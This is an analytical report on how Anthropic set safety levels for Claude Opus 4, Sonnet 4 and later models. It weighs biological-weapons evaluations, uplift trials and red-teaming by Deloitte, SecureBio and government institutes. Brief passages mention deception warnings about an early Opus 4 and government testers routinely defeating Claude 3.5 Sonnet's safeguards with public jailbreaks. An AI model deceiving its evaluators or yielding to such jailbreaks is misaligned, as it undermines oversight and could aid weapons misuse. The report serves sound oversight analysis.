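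Readers could reasonably discount these numbers somewhat. Taking the best of five attempts can overstate how much a model would help a novice, who may not be able to tell which of the five answers is right. For the second task, Anthropic also reported the highest performance across several snapshots, and part of Sonnet 4's score came from a helpful-only version because the main model refused some requests. These choices make sense in a test meant to catch danger early, but they mean that a score of 0.635 does not describe what an ordinary user would get from Sonnet 4.

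SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images, no longer helped to separate safer models from riskier ones. Anthropic set the threshold at 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all exceeded it. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower. Anthropic called the test saturated and did not treat the result as a reason to put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3.

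Ho and Berg thought this test more informative than the other common biology benchmarks because its questions cover practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory, and the experts answered questions in their own specialities. They also argued that a poor score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score might reflect either practical ability or only skill at answering exam questions. Both Claude 4 models had beaten the experts, so the test could no longer provide evidence that either one adds little risk.

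Anthropic also used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse: reading scientific figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning work. The threshold was human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 reached it on three but was far below it on figures, and Sonnet 4 was approaching the human level. Ho and Berg doubted that high scores on the benchmark indicate much danger. In the protocol questions, for example, the model must find errors that the test's designers put into published instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

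Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic changed how it treated the LAB-Bench benchmark. When it released Sonnet 3.7, the company called the benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold and did not mention its earlier judgement.

Deloitte's 33 knowledge questions gave the most reassuring result. Novices, people with relevant degrees, and experts with doctorates had answered them in the summer of 2024 for comparison. External experts graded the models' answers by hand. Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if a model matched or beat the experts on at least 27 questions. The Claude 4 models each beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and an even older Claude model.

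But 17 out of 33 is just over half. A model as good as the experts might be expected to beat them about half the time, so a model had to be clearly better than a specialist with a doctorate to reach 27. That is a very high bar for a threshold about helping novices, and Stein-Perlman counted it as the second absurd one. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because of the human grading. Oddly, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 here, though it did much better in the planning trial and the virology tasks. Perhaps Opus 4 had improved more at working through long problems than at recalling facts, or perhaps the grading was too noisy to show a difference.

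Readers cannot check which of these is right, because Anthropic gave no example question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that without an example from this test, it is unclear whether the model had to retrieve facts or reason about a plan, and whether it had to give broad summaries or precise technical answers. They used a standard checklist for biology and chemistry benchmarks to compare the Claude 4 system card with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best-documented benchmark in Anthropic's card met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part. None of the three companies stated concretely what results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. The comparison did not cover the uplift trial or the red-teaming.

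The last biological test came from SecureBio and concerned DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences, and the test measured whether a model could design material for any of ten disease-causing agents that would both work and escape these checks. The threshold was full success for at least one agent. All the models met one requirement or the other, but none met both together. The result is reassuring for both models, and it is easier to interpret than the others because passing would require something an attacker would have to do.

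### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The ASL-3 threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused its own tests on biology, where it thought the consequences could be largest. It relied on the two government institutes for chemical weapons and on the US nuclear security agency for radiological and nuclear weapons.

The nuclear agency's evaluations are not public. Anthropic wrote that they help the two organisations develop safety measures together, but gave no scores, thresholds or conclusions for any Claude model. The agency keeps the details secret even from Anthropic, so the company had to trust the agency's judgement more than Deloitte's. Deloitte's staff could show Anthropic the conversations on which they based their report.

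These gaps matter more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. Doubt about biology was enough to put Opus 4 under ASL-3, whatever the chemical and nuclear results were. To keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, Anthropic had to be satisfied that the model was below the threshold for every kind of weapon it covered. Anthropic did not produce all the evidence for that itself, so some must have come from governments. Outsiders cannot tell how strong that evidence was or whether the agencies had reservations.

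### Joint testing by the American and British institutes

Anthropic described the institutes' joint testing of Opus 4 in a short paragraph of the system card. Anthropic listed the subjects they covered (weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy) but gave no dates, methods or results, and did not say whether the institutes thought the model needed ASL-3.

The paragraph mentions only Opus 4. The institutes may have tested Sonnet 4 too, but there is no public record of it. If they tested only Opus 4 and found little chemical risk, Anthropic could reasonably have assumed that Sonnet 4, the weaker model, posed little risk too. Anthropic could have inferred much less about Sonnet 4 from a worrying finding in Opus 4.

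The institutes had been more open six months earlier. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint technical report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released it. They described their methods and findings on biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, and included the instructions for one of their automated graders. They have published nothing comparable on Opus 4.

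Later statements add little. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "benefited immensely" from pre-deployment testing with both institutes, but it gave no example. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers its research on more than 30 AI systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology, but it describes trends across the field rather than which protections a particular model needs. The public evidence doesn't show whether the institutes supported Anthropic's choices, disagreed with them or offered no view.

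The table sets out the ASL-3 evidence for both models. Except for the government work, the results come from Anthropic's system card.

| Evidence | Outsiders' part | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning uplift trial | Outside participants; Deloitte graded the plans | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant added risk from 5 times | 63% against 25% for controls; 2.53 times | 42% against 25% for controls; 1.70 times, with an earlier snapshot |
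| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte staff questioned the models for three days | No fixed mark; expert judgement | Substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process; critical errors remained | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm; critical errors remained |
| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop them | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.635 |
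| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio wrote it | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the threshold; test saturated | Above the threshold; test saturated |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | FutureHouse wrote it | Human level on all four parts | Human level or better on three | Approaching human level |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Deloitte wrote them; external experts graded them | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
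| DNA-screening test | SecureBio wrote it | Full success for at least one agent | Not reached | Not reached |
| Chemical weapons | Analysis by the British and American institutes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Evaluation by the US nuclear security agency | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Joint pre-deployment testing | The British and American institutes ran it | Unpublished | Tested; results unpublished | No public record of a test |

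## Did those findings bring about the ASL-3 decision?

Outside testers' findings probably did not bring about the decision to put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4. Some time after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next top model those protections whether or not tests had shown a need. The findings did more to shape Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4. They may have mattered most to the decision to leave Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, which attracted much less attention.

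Anthropic's documents support two readings of the Opus 4 decision. Testers' warnings may have helped persuade the company, or they may have confirmed a choice it had already made.

### Evidence that testers influenced Anthropic

In the system card, Anthropic explained how it chose the levels. It listed "more concerning behavior in expert red-teaming sessions" among the signs that Opus 4 had become more capable, then ended by citing the outside red-teaming partners who had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic repeated the partners' remark when it explained the decision in its companion report on the ASL-3 safeguards.

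Anthropic may have learned something from the remark that its own staff could not easily find out. Specialist testers often work for more than one developer, so "any model" could include competitors' models, which Anthropic's engineers would know less well than their own.

Warnings could also strongly influence the decision, because under the policy doubt alone was enough for ASL-3. Deloitte's specialists had reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a biological weapon. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have overruled them, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have seen the feedback. Deloitte had also graded the uplift trial and helped build the long virology tasks, so outsiders had largely produced the evidence that worried Anthropic most.

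Some press coverage suggests the same. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Opus 4 triggered the ASL-3 protections after "safety evaluators" found that it might help novices build bioweapons. He did not say whether these evaluators worked for Anthropic.

But the partners compared Opus 4 with other models, not with the ASL-3 threshold, and a model can differ sharply from its predecessors and still be below the threshold. The unnamed partners might include Apollo Research, which had warned about deception in an early version of Opus 4, so part of the remark may not be about weapons. In the companion report, Anthropic first gave the model's superior test results as a reason and then introduced the remark with "Moreover", which suggests the remark was a supporting reason.

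### Evidence that Anthropic had already decided

Three months before it released Opus 4, Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at ASL-2 but that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would require ASL-3. It had already made significant progress on the safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relying only on the public document, came to a similar view in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025). He thought things looked good for now but that models were "rapidly approaching the danger zone".

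The companion report explains that, after the launch of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic said it wanted to be ready before the policy required the protections, and it wanted to start early because it expected to revise them repeatedly. Neither reason depended on what testers might find in Opus 4.

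Anthropic's announcement, published with the release, gave much the same history in slightly weaker terms. The company said it had anticipated when it launched Sonnet 3.7 that it might move to ASL-3, and that it "proactively decided" to do so while preparing to release Opus 4. The part of the announcement explaining its reasons does not mention outside testers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, did not credit outsiders with the decision in his interview with TIME either. According to Perrigo, he said that in internal testing Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had, and he cited the company's own modelling. Earlier in May, while Anthropic was finishing the safeguards, he had told the magazine that the company was "trying to be proactively prepared".

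Other evidence fits this account. Before the launch, Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, invited researchers to attack the new ASL-3 filters. The filters were applied to Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to guard against, which suggests that it expected the standard to apply soon.

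The testing plan also offers evidence about what led to the decision. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a priority, although it would have had to do this to release Opus 4 under ASL-2. However, Anthropic wrote this after it had the results, so it may have described the plan to fit them.

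Kaplan's phrase "internal testing" does not rule out a role for outsiders. Perrigo reported in the same article that biosecurity experts had graded the uplift trials. Anthropic's staff could reasonably call a test internal because they ran it, even though outsiders did much of the work.

### How firm was the advance decision?

Anthropic has not said when it made the advance decision. The training data for Opus 4 included web pages from as late as March 2025, so nobody can have tested the finished model before then. Findings about Opus 4 could hardly have influenced a decision made in the week after Sonnet 3.7 launched, but testers might already have shared early impressions of the new model if Anthropic decided in April.

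Anthropic also published its clearest statement of the plan in May, after it knew the outcome, and may have remembered the plan as firmer than it was. In February, it had written only that the next model might well need ASL-3.

Even a firm plan can change, and ASL-3 had drawbacks. Its filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, and Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic did not want to affect its customers. If Opus 4 had looked harmless, someone might have proposed saving the new protections for a later model, and Deloitte's findings would have made that harder to defend. The findings would then have influenced the decision, but nothing Anthropic has published suggests that anyone there wanted to abandon the plan.

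Outsiders may have had more effect one model earlier, with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic based its February forecast on its recent tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and outsiders had contributed to these too. Deloitte graded the uplift trials, in which participants recruited through the company Sepal averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, and one employee scored 91%. The model also scored 69.7% on a long virology task that Anthropic had developed with SecureBio and Deloitte, which was too high to rule out ASL-3 but too low to show that the model needed it.

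From its red-teaming, Deloitte concluded in February that Sonnet 3.7 did not appear to have capabilities that warranted ASL-3, because the model still made critical errors. Some experts, however, flagged notable improvements in its knowledge of some of the steps toward a weapon. Deloitte therefore did not tell Anthropic to raise the level for Sonnet 3.7, but it helped to measure a trend that Anthropic then projected onto the next model.

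It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have planned for ASL-3 without those measurements. Its employees' scores rose about as much as those of the outside participants, but Deloitte graded both groups. Still, the company had been working on the filters before it released Sonnet 3.7, so it was already preparing for a more dangerous model. Outside work probably had more effect on when Anthropic expected to need ASL-3 than on whether it expected to need it.

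### Was there enough doubt without the outside findings?

If Anthropic had not decided in advance, it would have had to judge from the evidence whether it could rule out ASL-3. Removing the evidence piece by piece shows how much that decision would have depended on outside testers.

The uplift trial alone did not settle the matter. The ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 was under the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. In February, it had accepted a ratio of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, which was 75% of the limit, whereas the ratio for Opus 4 was 90%. Anthropic had not said in advance how close to the limit a ratio could be, so its staff had to judge.

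Deloitte's grading affected how close the result looked to the limit. Under its updated rubric, the uplift from Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53, down from 2.1. If the change had the same proportional effect on the newer models, the old rubric would have given about 3.5 for Opus 4, which is over the limit, and 2.3 for Sonnet 4, which is still under it. This calculation is rough, because a new rubric need not change every score in proportion, but it suggests that an outsider's choice of rubric can determine whether a model looks acceptable. The choice probably did not affect the level here, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 even with the lower figure.

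The virology results were a stronger reason for doubt. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on one task and between the rule-out and rule-in marks on the other. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did not need to, because both scores were too high to help rule ASL-3 out. These results would have been an obstacle to ASL-2 even without Deloitte's red-teaming report.

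The table applies the policy's rule to the evidence that would remain if more and more of the outside testers' work were removed. The entries for Sonnet 4 are less certain because they depend on how much doubt Anthropic would have accepted.

| Evidence removed | Biological evidence that remains | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's red-teaming report | Uplift trial, virology tasks and the other tests | ASL-3 | ASL-2 still possible, but no expert opinion to offset the virology scores |
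| Everything Deloitte judged, graded or helped to build | Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and the DNA-screening test | Probably ASL-3 | Doubtful |
| Every test that outsiders built, graded or took part in | No published results | ASL-3 by default | ASL-3 by default |

The last row is somewhat artificial. With no test results, Anthropic could not have shown that any new model was safe, so its own rule would have required ASL-3 for both. But in reality it would have written more tests or bought them from someone else. Public multiple-choice tests would have been a poor substitute. Ho and Berg found that AI systems had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of them.

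Deloitte's report, the virology scores and the uplift result each gave Anthropic a reason not to rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. Outsiders helped produce all of this evidence, but no single finding of theirs was necessary for the ASL-3 decision, because the other reasons would have remained without it.

The advance decision may also have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it could not rule out ASL-3. If the safeguards had not been ready, that admission would have meant delaying its best model. Some staff might have argued that a ratio of 2.53 was below the limit and that the model's critical errors made it safe enough. With the safeguards nearly finished, they had less reason to argue. A warning from Deloitte might have changed the outcome at a less prepared company, but Anthropic was already building the protections that such a warning would have required.

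Once testing ended without ruling ASL-3 out, the ASL-3 standard was compulsory, whatever Anthropic had planned in February or March. The decision was therefore less voluntary than Anthropic's description of it as a precaution suggests. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

### Why Opus 4 did not need ASL-4

Before applying ASL-3, Anthropic also had to confirm that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Outsiders contributed to all three biological tests on this question, and their findings were mostly reassuring.

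An unnamed expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing the design of biological weapons with versions of Opus 4. The expert found that the model could help somewhat in at least one place, but was about as capable overall as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help other experts to a seriously concerning degree.

The AI company Faculty helped develop six computational biology tasks. Both Claude 4 models clearly scored below the rule-out mark on four of them. On the other two, a substantial share of their answers scored above the lower mark. Anthropic discounted some high scores because the tasks were meant to test work on new pathogens, and the models could find answers in published papers or recall them from training. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on SecureBio's questions about creative biological engineering, compared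 with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic treated this result as only weak evidence.

An alarming finding here could have been very disruptive, because Anthropic had not fully defined the ASL-4 protections and could not have put them in place immediately. But the tests broadly agreed, and Anthropic described the model as still far from the threshold. Anthropic would probably have chosen the same level without the expert's report, but without any of the three tests it would have had no published biological evidence that ASL-3 was enough.

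### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

The advance decision covered only Anthropic's most advanced model, so it did not determine the safety level for Sonnet 4. Anthropic needed evidence that Sonnet 4 did not require ASL-3.

Sonnet 4's results on the virology tasks were not reassuring, because both scores fell in the range that called for additional evaluation. The model's uplift ratio of 1.70 was more reassuring, but it came from an earlier and probably weaker snapshot.

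Deloitte helped to fill this gap with its opinion that Sonnet 4 was similar to Sonnet 3.7 and had not improved enough to increase harm. In the system card's summaries of the results, Anthropic attributed the red-teaming of Opus 4 to "external partners" but named Deloitte when it explained why Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold. This suggests that Anthropic wanted readers to give the firm's opinion some weight in the Sonnet 4 decision, though it may also have named Deloitte to make the decision look well supported.

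This reasoning had a precedent. In February, Sonnet 3.7 also scored between the two marks on a virology task. Deloitte advised that the model did not warrant ASL-3, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. If Sonnet 4 was much like Sonnet 3.7, the same level seemed appropriate. The virology scores can't be used to confirm that the models were alike, because Anthropic must have changed the tasks or the scoring between February and May. Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7% in February, higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores, yet Anthropic reported in May that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks.

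Comparing a model with its predecessor can also hide gradual change, because a series of small gains can cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in the same system card, in comparisons of creative biology scores. The warning also applies to Sonnet 4. Its similarity to Sonnet 3.7 was only moderately reassuring, because results for Sonnet 3.7 had led the company to predict that its next model might need ASL-3.

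Without Deloitte's report, Anthropic might well still have kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It would still have had the uplift result, the failed DNA-screening test and scores below its threshold on the bioweapons knowledge questions. It was already willing to accept imperfect evidence, since it planned further work on the uplift trial but did not expect the results to change its decision. The large gap between the two Claude 4 models also made it easier to treat Sonnet 4 as the safer one.

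A strict reading of the policy would lead to a different answer. The virology scores meant that more evaluation was needed, and Deloitte's sessions were the only other published evidence in which specialists directly judged whether the model would increase harm. Without those sessions, Anthropic would have had to explain why weaker tests were enough.

If Deloitte had reported that Sonnet 4 substantially increased risk, Anthropic would have found ASL-2 very hard to defend. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could probably have extended them to Sonnet 4, though with some drawbacks for users of the cheaper model. Deloitte's judgement was therefore a check on the decision, but it may not have changed the level, because Anthropic might have chosen ASL-2 without it.

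Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently is more likely than its other May 2025 choices to have depended on an outside opinion. A draft of the Sonnet 4 capability report written before Deloitte's sessions might show whether Anthropic had already settled on ASL-2.

### Did Anthropic ever settle the question?

Anthropic presented ASL-3 for Opus 4 as provisional. In the companion report, it wrote that it was still evaluating whether the model needed the standard, and that it might return to ASL-2 if the model did not. It explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Kaplan also told TIME that the company could lower the protections if further testing supported this.

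The provisional label had little effect on how Anthropic protected Opus 4, but it made the company's earlier promises harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely argued that Anthropic might have abandoned that promise by releasing Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely responded that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. A reader of his article then asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3.

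The question was still open in August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the updated model, like Opus 4, was under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure". The policy required a full new assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests and referred readers to the original decision.

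An outside finding could have lowered the level later. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices, which might have supported a return to ASL-2. But its results appeared in 2026, when Anthropic was already releasing more capable models, so Opus 4's level mattered much less.

One of those models was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Mowshowitz judged in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that releasing it as an ASL-3 model was correct, but he thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

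## Did outside findings move any other level before 2026's new policy?

No public document shows an outside finding raising or lowering the level of any other Claude model before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. But Anthropic came to depend more on outside experts. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, its automated tests could no longer show that ASL-4 was unnecessary, so it relied mainly on trials with human participants and on expert red-teaming. If that work had produced alarming results, Anthropic would have had little evidence for staying at ASL-3.

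### ASL-2 decisions in 2024 and early 2025

Between March 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic kept four successive leading models at ASL-2, and governments began testing Claude. Far stronger models have since replaced all four.

Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, under version 1.0 of the policy. METR had advised on the policy's tests for autonomous behaviour, but that does not show whether outsiders affected the model's level.

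The British institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. METR initially explored the model's ability to work autonomously. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's brief account of this work. In the quoted passage, Anthropic described no findings and did not connect the tests with its decision to keep the model at ASL-2. The post also argues that the British institute probably had only shallow access, which would make a reassuring result less informative.

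There is much more evidence on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024, a week after version 2.0 of the policy took effect. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) summarises the two government institutes' joint testing, in which they ran separate but complementary tests in biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Some tests were sets of questions, and in others the model worked as an agent with software tools. A scientific expert also watched the model work, and machine-learning experts tried to "jailbreak" it, or get around its safeguards.

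The institutes compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release, so the findings could have affected the level unless Anthropic had already set it.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
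| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the most that people achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% solved | 64% solved |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% solved | 35% solved |

Some of these gaps are small. On the American cybersecurity challenges, the difference is one out of 40, and US AISI and UK AISI warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

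In biology, the American institute found the model did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and in most cases much worse than human experts. When testers gave it bioinformatics tools, it improved and sometimes beat the experts. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. The published results mostly support ASL-2, but the improvement with tools shows that a model can become more capable after its developer has finished testing it.

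The tests were poorly suited to choosing a safety level, and the institutes did not mention one in their summary. They compared Claude with other 2024 models, which they said was only to measure relative improvement. Anthropic's threshold depended on how much a model would help people compared with the resources available in 2023, so Claude's performance relative to its rivals could not show whether it had crossed that threshold.

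Most worryingly, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most cases on the version that the American institute tested, and the British institute also routinely got around the safeguards. These findings alone would not have raised the level, because Anthropic's case for ASL-2 was that the model lacked dangerous abilities. If that was true, even a jailbroken model could not help much with a catastrophe.

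Outsiders may have had more influence on the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when Deloitte advised that the model did not warrant ASL-3 despite a borderline virology score. A warning from Deloitte would probably have forced Anthropic to delay the release, because Anthropic had not finished its ASL-3 safeguards. But the uplift ratio was below the acceptable limit, so Anthropic might have chosen ASL-2 even without Deloitte's advice.

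### How Claude Sonnet reached ASL-3

Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in May 2025 but released its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3 in September. Sonnet 4 had scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two long virology tasks. Anthropic later reported scores of 0.89 and 0.88 for Sonnet 4.5, both above the 80% rule-in mark.

Outsiders had helped build these tasks, so they may have contributed to the change through test design. But the level probably did not depend on their work. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on both tasks than Opus 4, which already had ASL-3 protections, so Anthropic could hardly have justified weaker protections for Sonnet 4.5. Another reasonable virology test would probably have led Anthropic to the same conclusion.

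### Early evidence against ASL-4

From Opus 4 onwards, the main question about each leading model was whether it needed ASL-4. For weapons, this depended on CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state programmes. In November 2025, Anthropic described such help as raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. Anthropic couldn't assess this by testing novices, so it needed expert participants and some knowledge of what such programmes lack.

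In May 2025, Anthropic judged Opus 4 substantially below its ASL-4 thresholds. The outside evidence was mostly reassuring, but SecureBio's questions on creative biology were already of limited use. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, while the model averaged 45%. Anthropic therefore counted a score as weak evidence against ASL-4 only if it was about the same as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

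Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 without new findings from outside testers. It ran only automated tests, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, and did not arrange new government testing before release. It argued that the outside assessments of Opus 4 still applied because the new model was only slightly better. Results from the tests that outsiders had helped build supported this. Like Opus 4, Opus 4.1 stayed below the rule-out mark on four of Faculty's six computational biology tasks, and it scored 0.48 on creative biology, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4 in the same round of testing.

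### A warning about Claude Opus 4.5

The first public sign of trouble came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Deloitte had designed a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Some could use Claude, while others had only the internet. Deloitte also wrote the scoring rubric, which counted up to 18 critical failures, each of which would probably make a protocol unworkable.

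Anthropic decided in advance that it would be an important signal of growing capability if people using the model averaged either more than twice the control group's score or fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

People using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, or 1.97 times the control group's score, and made 5.8 critical failures. People using Opus 4 had scored 1.82 times their control group's score, with about 8.4 critical failures. The comparison is imperfect because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic tried to correct for this by comparing each group with its own control group.

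Opus 4.5 came very close to the uplift limit, a ratio of 2. Its control group must have scored about 0.339, and a score below 0.334 would have put the ratio over the limit. Anthropic did not publish the uncertainty in the ratio, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

In May, Anthropic had refused to rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 when the uplift was 90% of the limit. The Opus 4.5 result was more than 98% of its limit, but Anthropic ruled out the higher level.

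There were some reasons to treat the two cases differently. The May limit was the most uplift Anthropic considered acceptable, while passing the November one would only have signaled growing capability. Anthropic also called the November thresholds highly conservative, because people who still made several critical failures would not have produced a working protocol and success on paper may not carry over to a laboratory. But the May trial was also a paper exercise, in which every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic had then kept a low limit to be cautious.

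Red-teaming of Opus 4.5 was less reassuring than that of Opus 4. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing biological weapons design with Opus 4.5, then wrote a report on whether releasing it would meaningfully help experts develop new biological threats. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced some creative ideas that the specialist considered credible for enhanced threats. It also made fewer critical errors when an expert questioned it. Anthropic called this "a preliminary early warning sign" and promised more testing.

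CAISI, the American government institute, also red-teamed the model for at least two or three days within one week. It assessed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and come up with novel biological threats. Anthropic did not publish CAISI's results. It wrote only that red-teaming by various third parties had shown some increase in risk, though not enough to require more protection. The wording leaves unclear whether the testers or Anthropic judged the increase too small.

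Anthropic admitted that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" for Opus 4.5 than it would have liked, though elsewhere in the same system card it judged current models to be "significantly far away" from the threshold. It said much of its doubt came from a poor understanding of the threat, partly because it lacked access to restricted information about state weapons programmes. CAISI and other government testers may have known more about those programmes, so their unpublished views could have been especially valuable, whichever level they favoured.

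Anthropic seems to have accepted more doubt about ASL-4 than about ASL-3. One possible reason is that it had nearly finished the ASL-3 safeguards when it tested Opus 4, but had no ASL-4 safeguards ready for Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore held the specialist's warning to a much higher standard than Deloitte's in May, and the warning did not change the level.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the loss of automated tests

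By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use Faculty's automated tests to help show that Opus 4.6 was safe, because the model scored above the rule-out mark on all six tasks. Opus 4.5 had done so on three.

The creative biology scores show the kind of gradual change that Anthropic had warned about. Each new Opus model scored only a little higher than the last until Opus 4.6, but in a year scores rose by almost half, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.41 to 0.603. Under the rule Anthropic used in May 2025, a score that far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would no longer have counted as evidence against ASL-4.

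| Evidence on ASL-4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty tasks above the rule-out mark | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SecureBio's creative biology questions | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.524 | 0.603 |
| Critical failures in Deloitte's virus protocol trial, out of 18 | 8.4 | No trial | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Time allowed in that trial | 2 days | No trial | 4 days | 3 days |
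| Expert red-teaming | One expert; about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | One expert; some credible new ideas | More than a dozen experts; useful, but not consistently creative |

Anthropic did not list the virus protocol trial among its ASL-4 tests when it released Opus 4. It published Opus 4's result from the trial only in November 2025, so the result may not have been available for the May decision.

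Anthropic cited the same kind of trial as a main reason for ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6. People using the new model averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still led people to write protocols that would not work. But these participants had one day less than those in the Opus 4.5 trial, and Anthropic accepted that this might explain some of the difference, so the trial is weak evidence that the newer model was less capable.

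After more analysis and consultation with experts, Anthropic also lowered the threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8. This is one of the few places where Anthropic openly credited expert advice with changing how it judged a model, although it did not name the experts or say whether they came from outside the company. In November, it had said it was asking more virologists for feedback on the trial.

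The change made ASL-4 easier to rule out. Under the old threshold, an average of three failures would have been an important warning, but under the new one it would not. Anthropic argued that the stricter number better reflects the obstacles people face when carrying out a complex protocol in the physical world. This is reasonable if a single critical failure usually ruins the work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was on the safe side of both thresholds.

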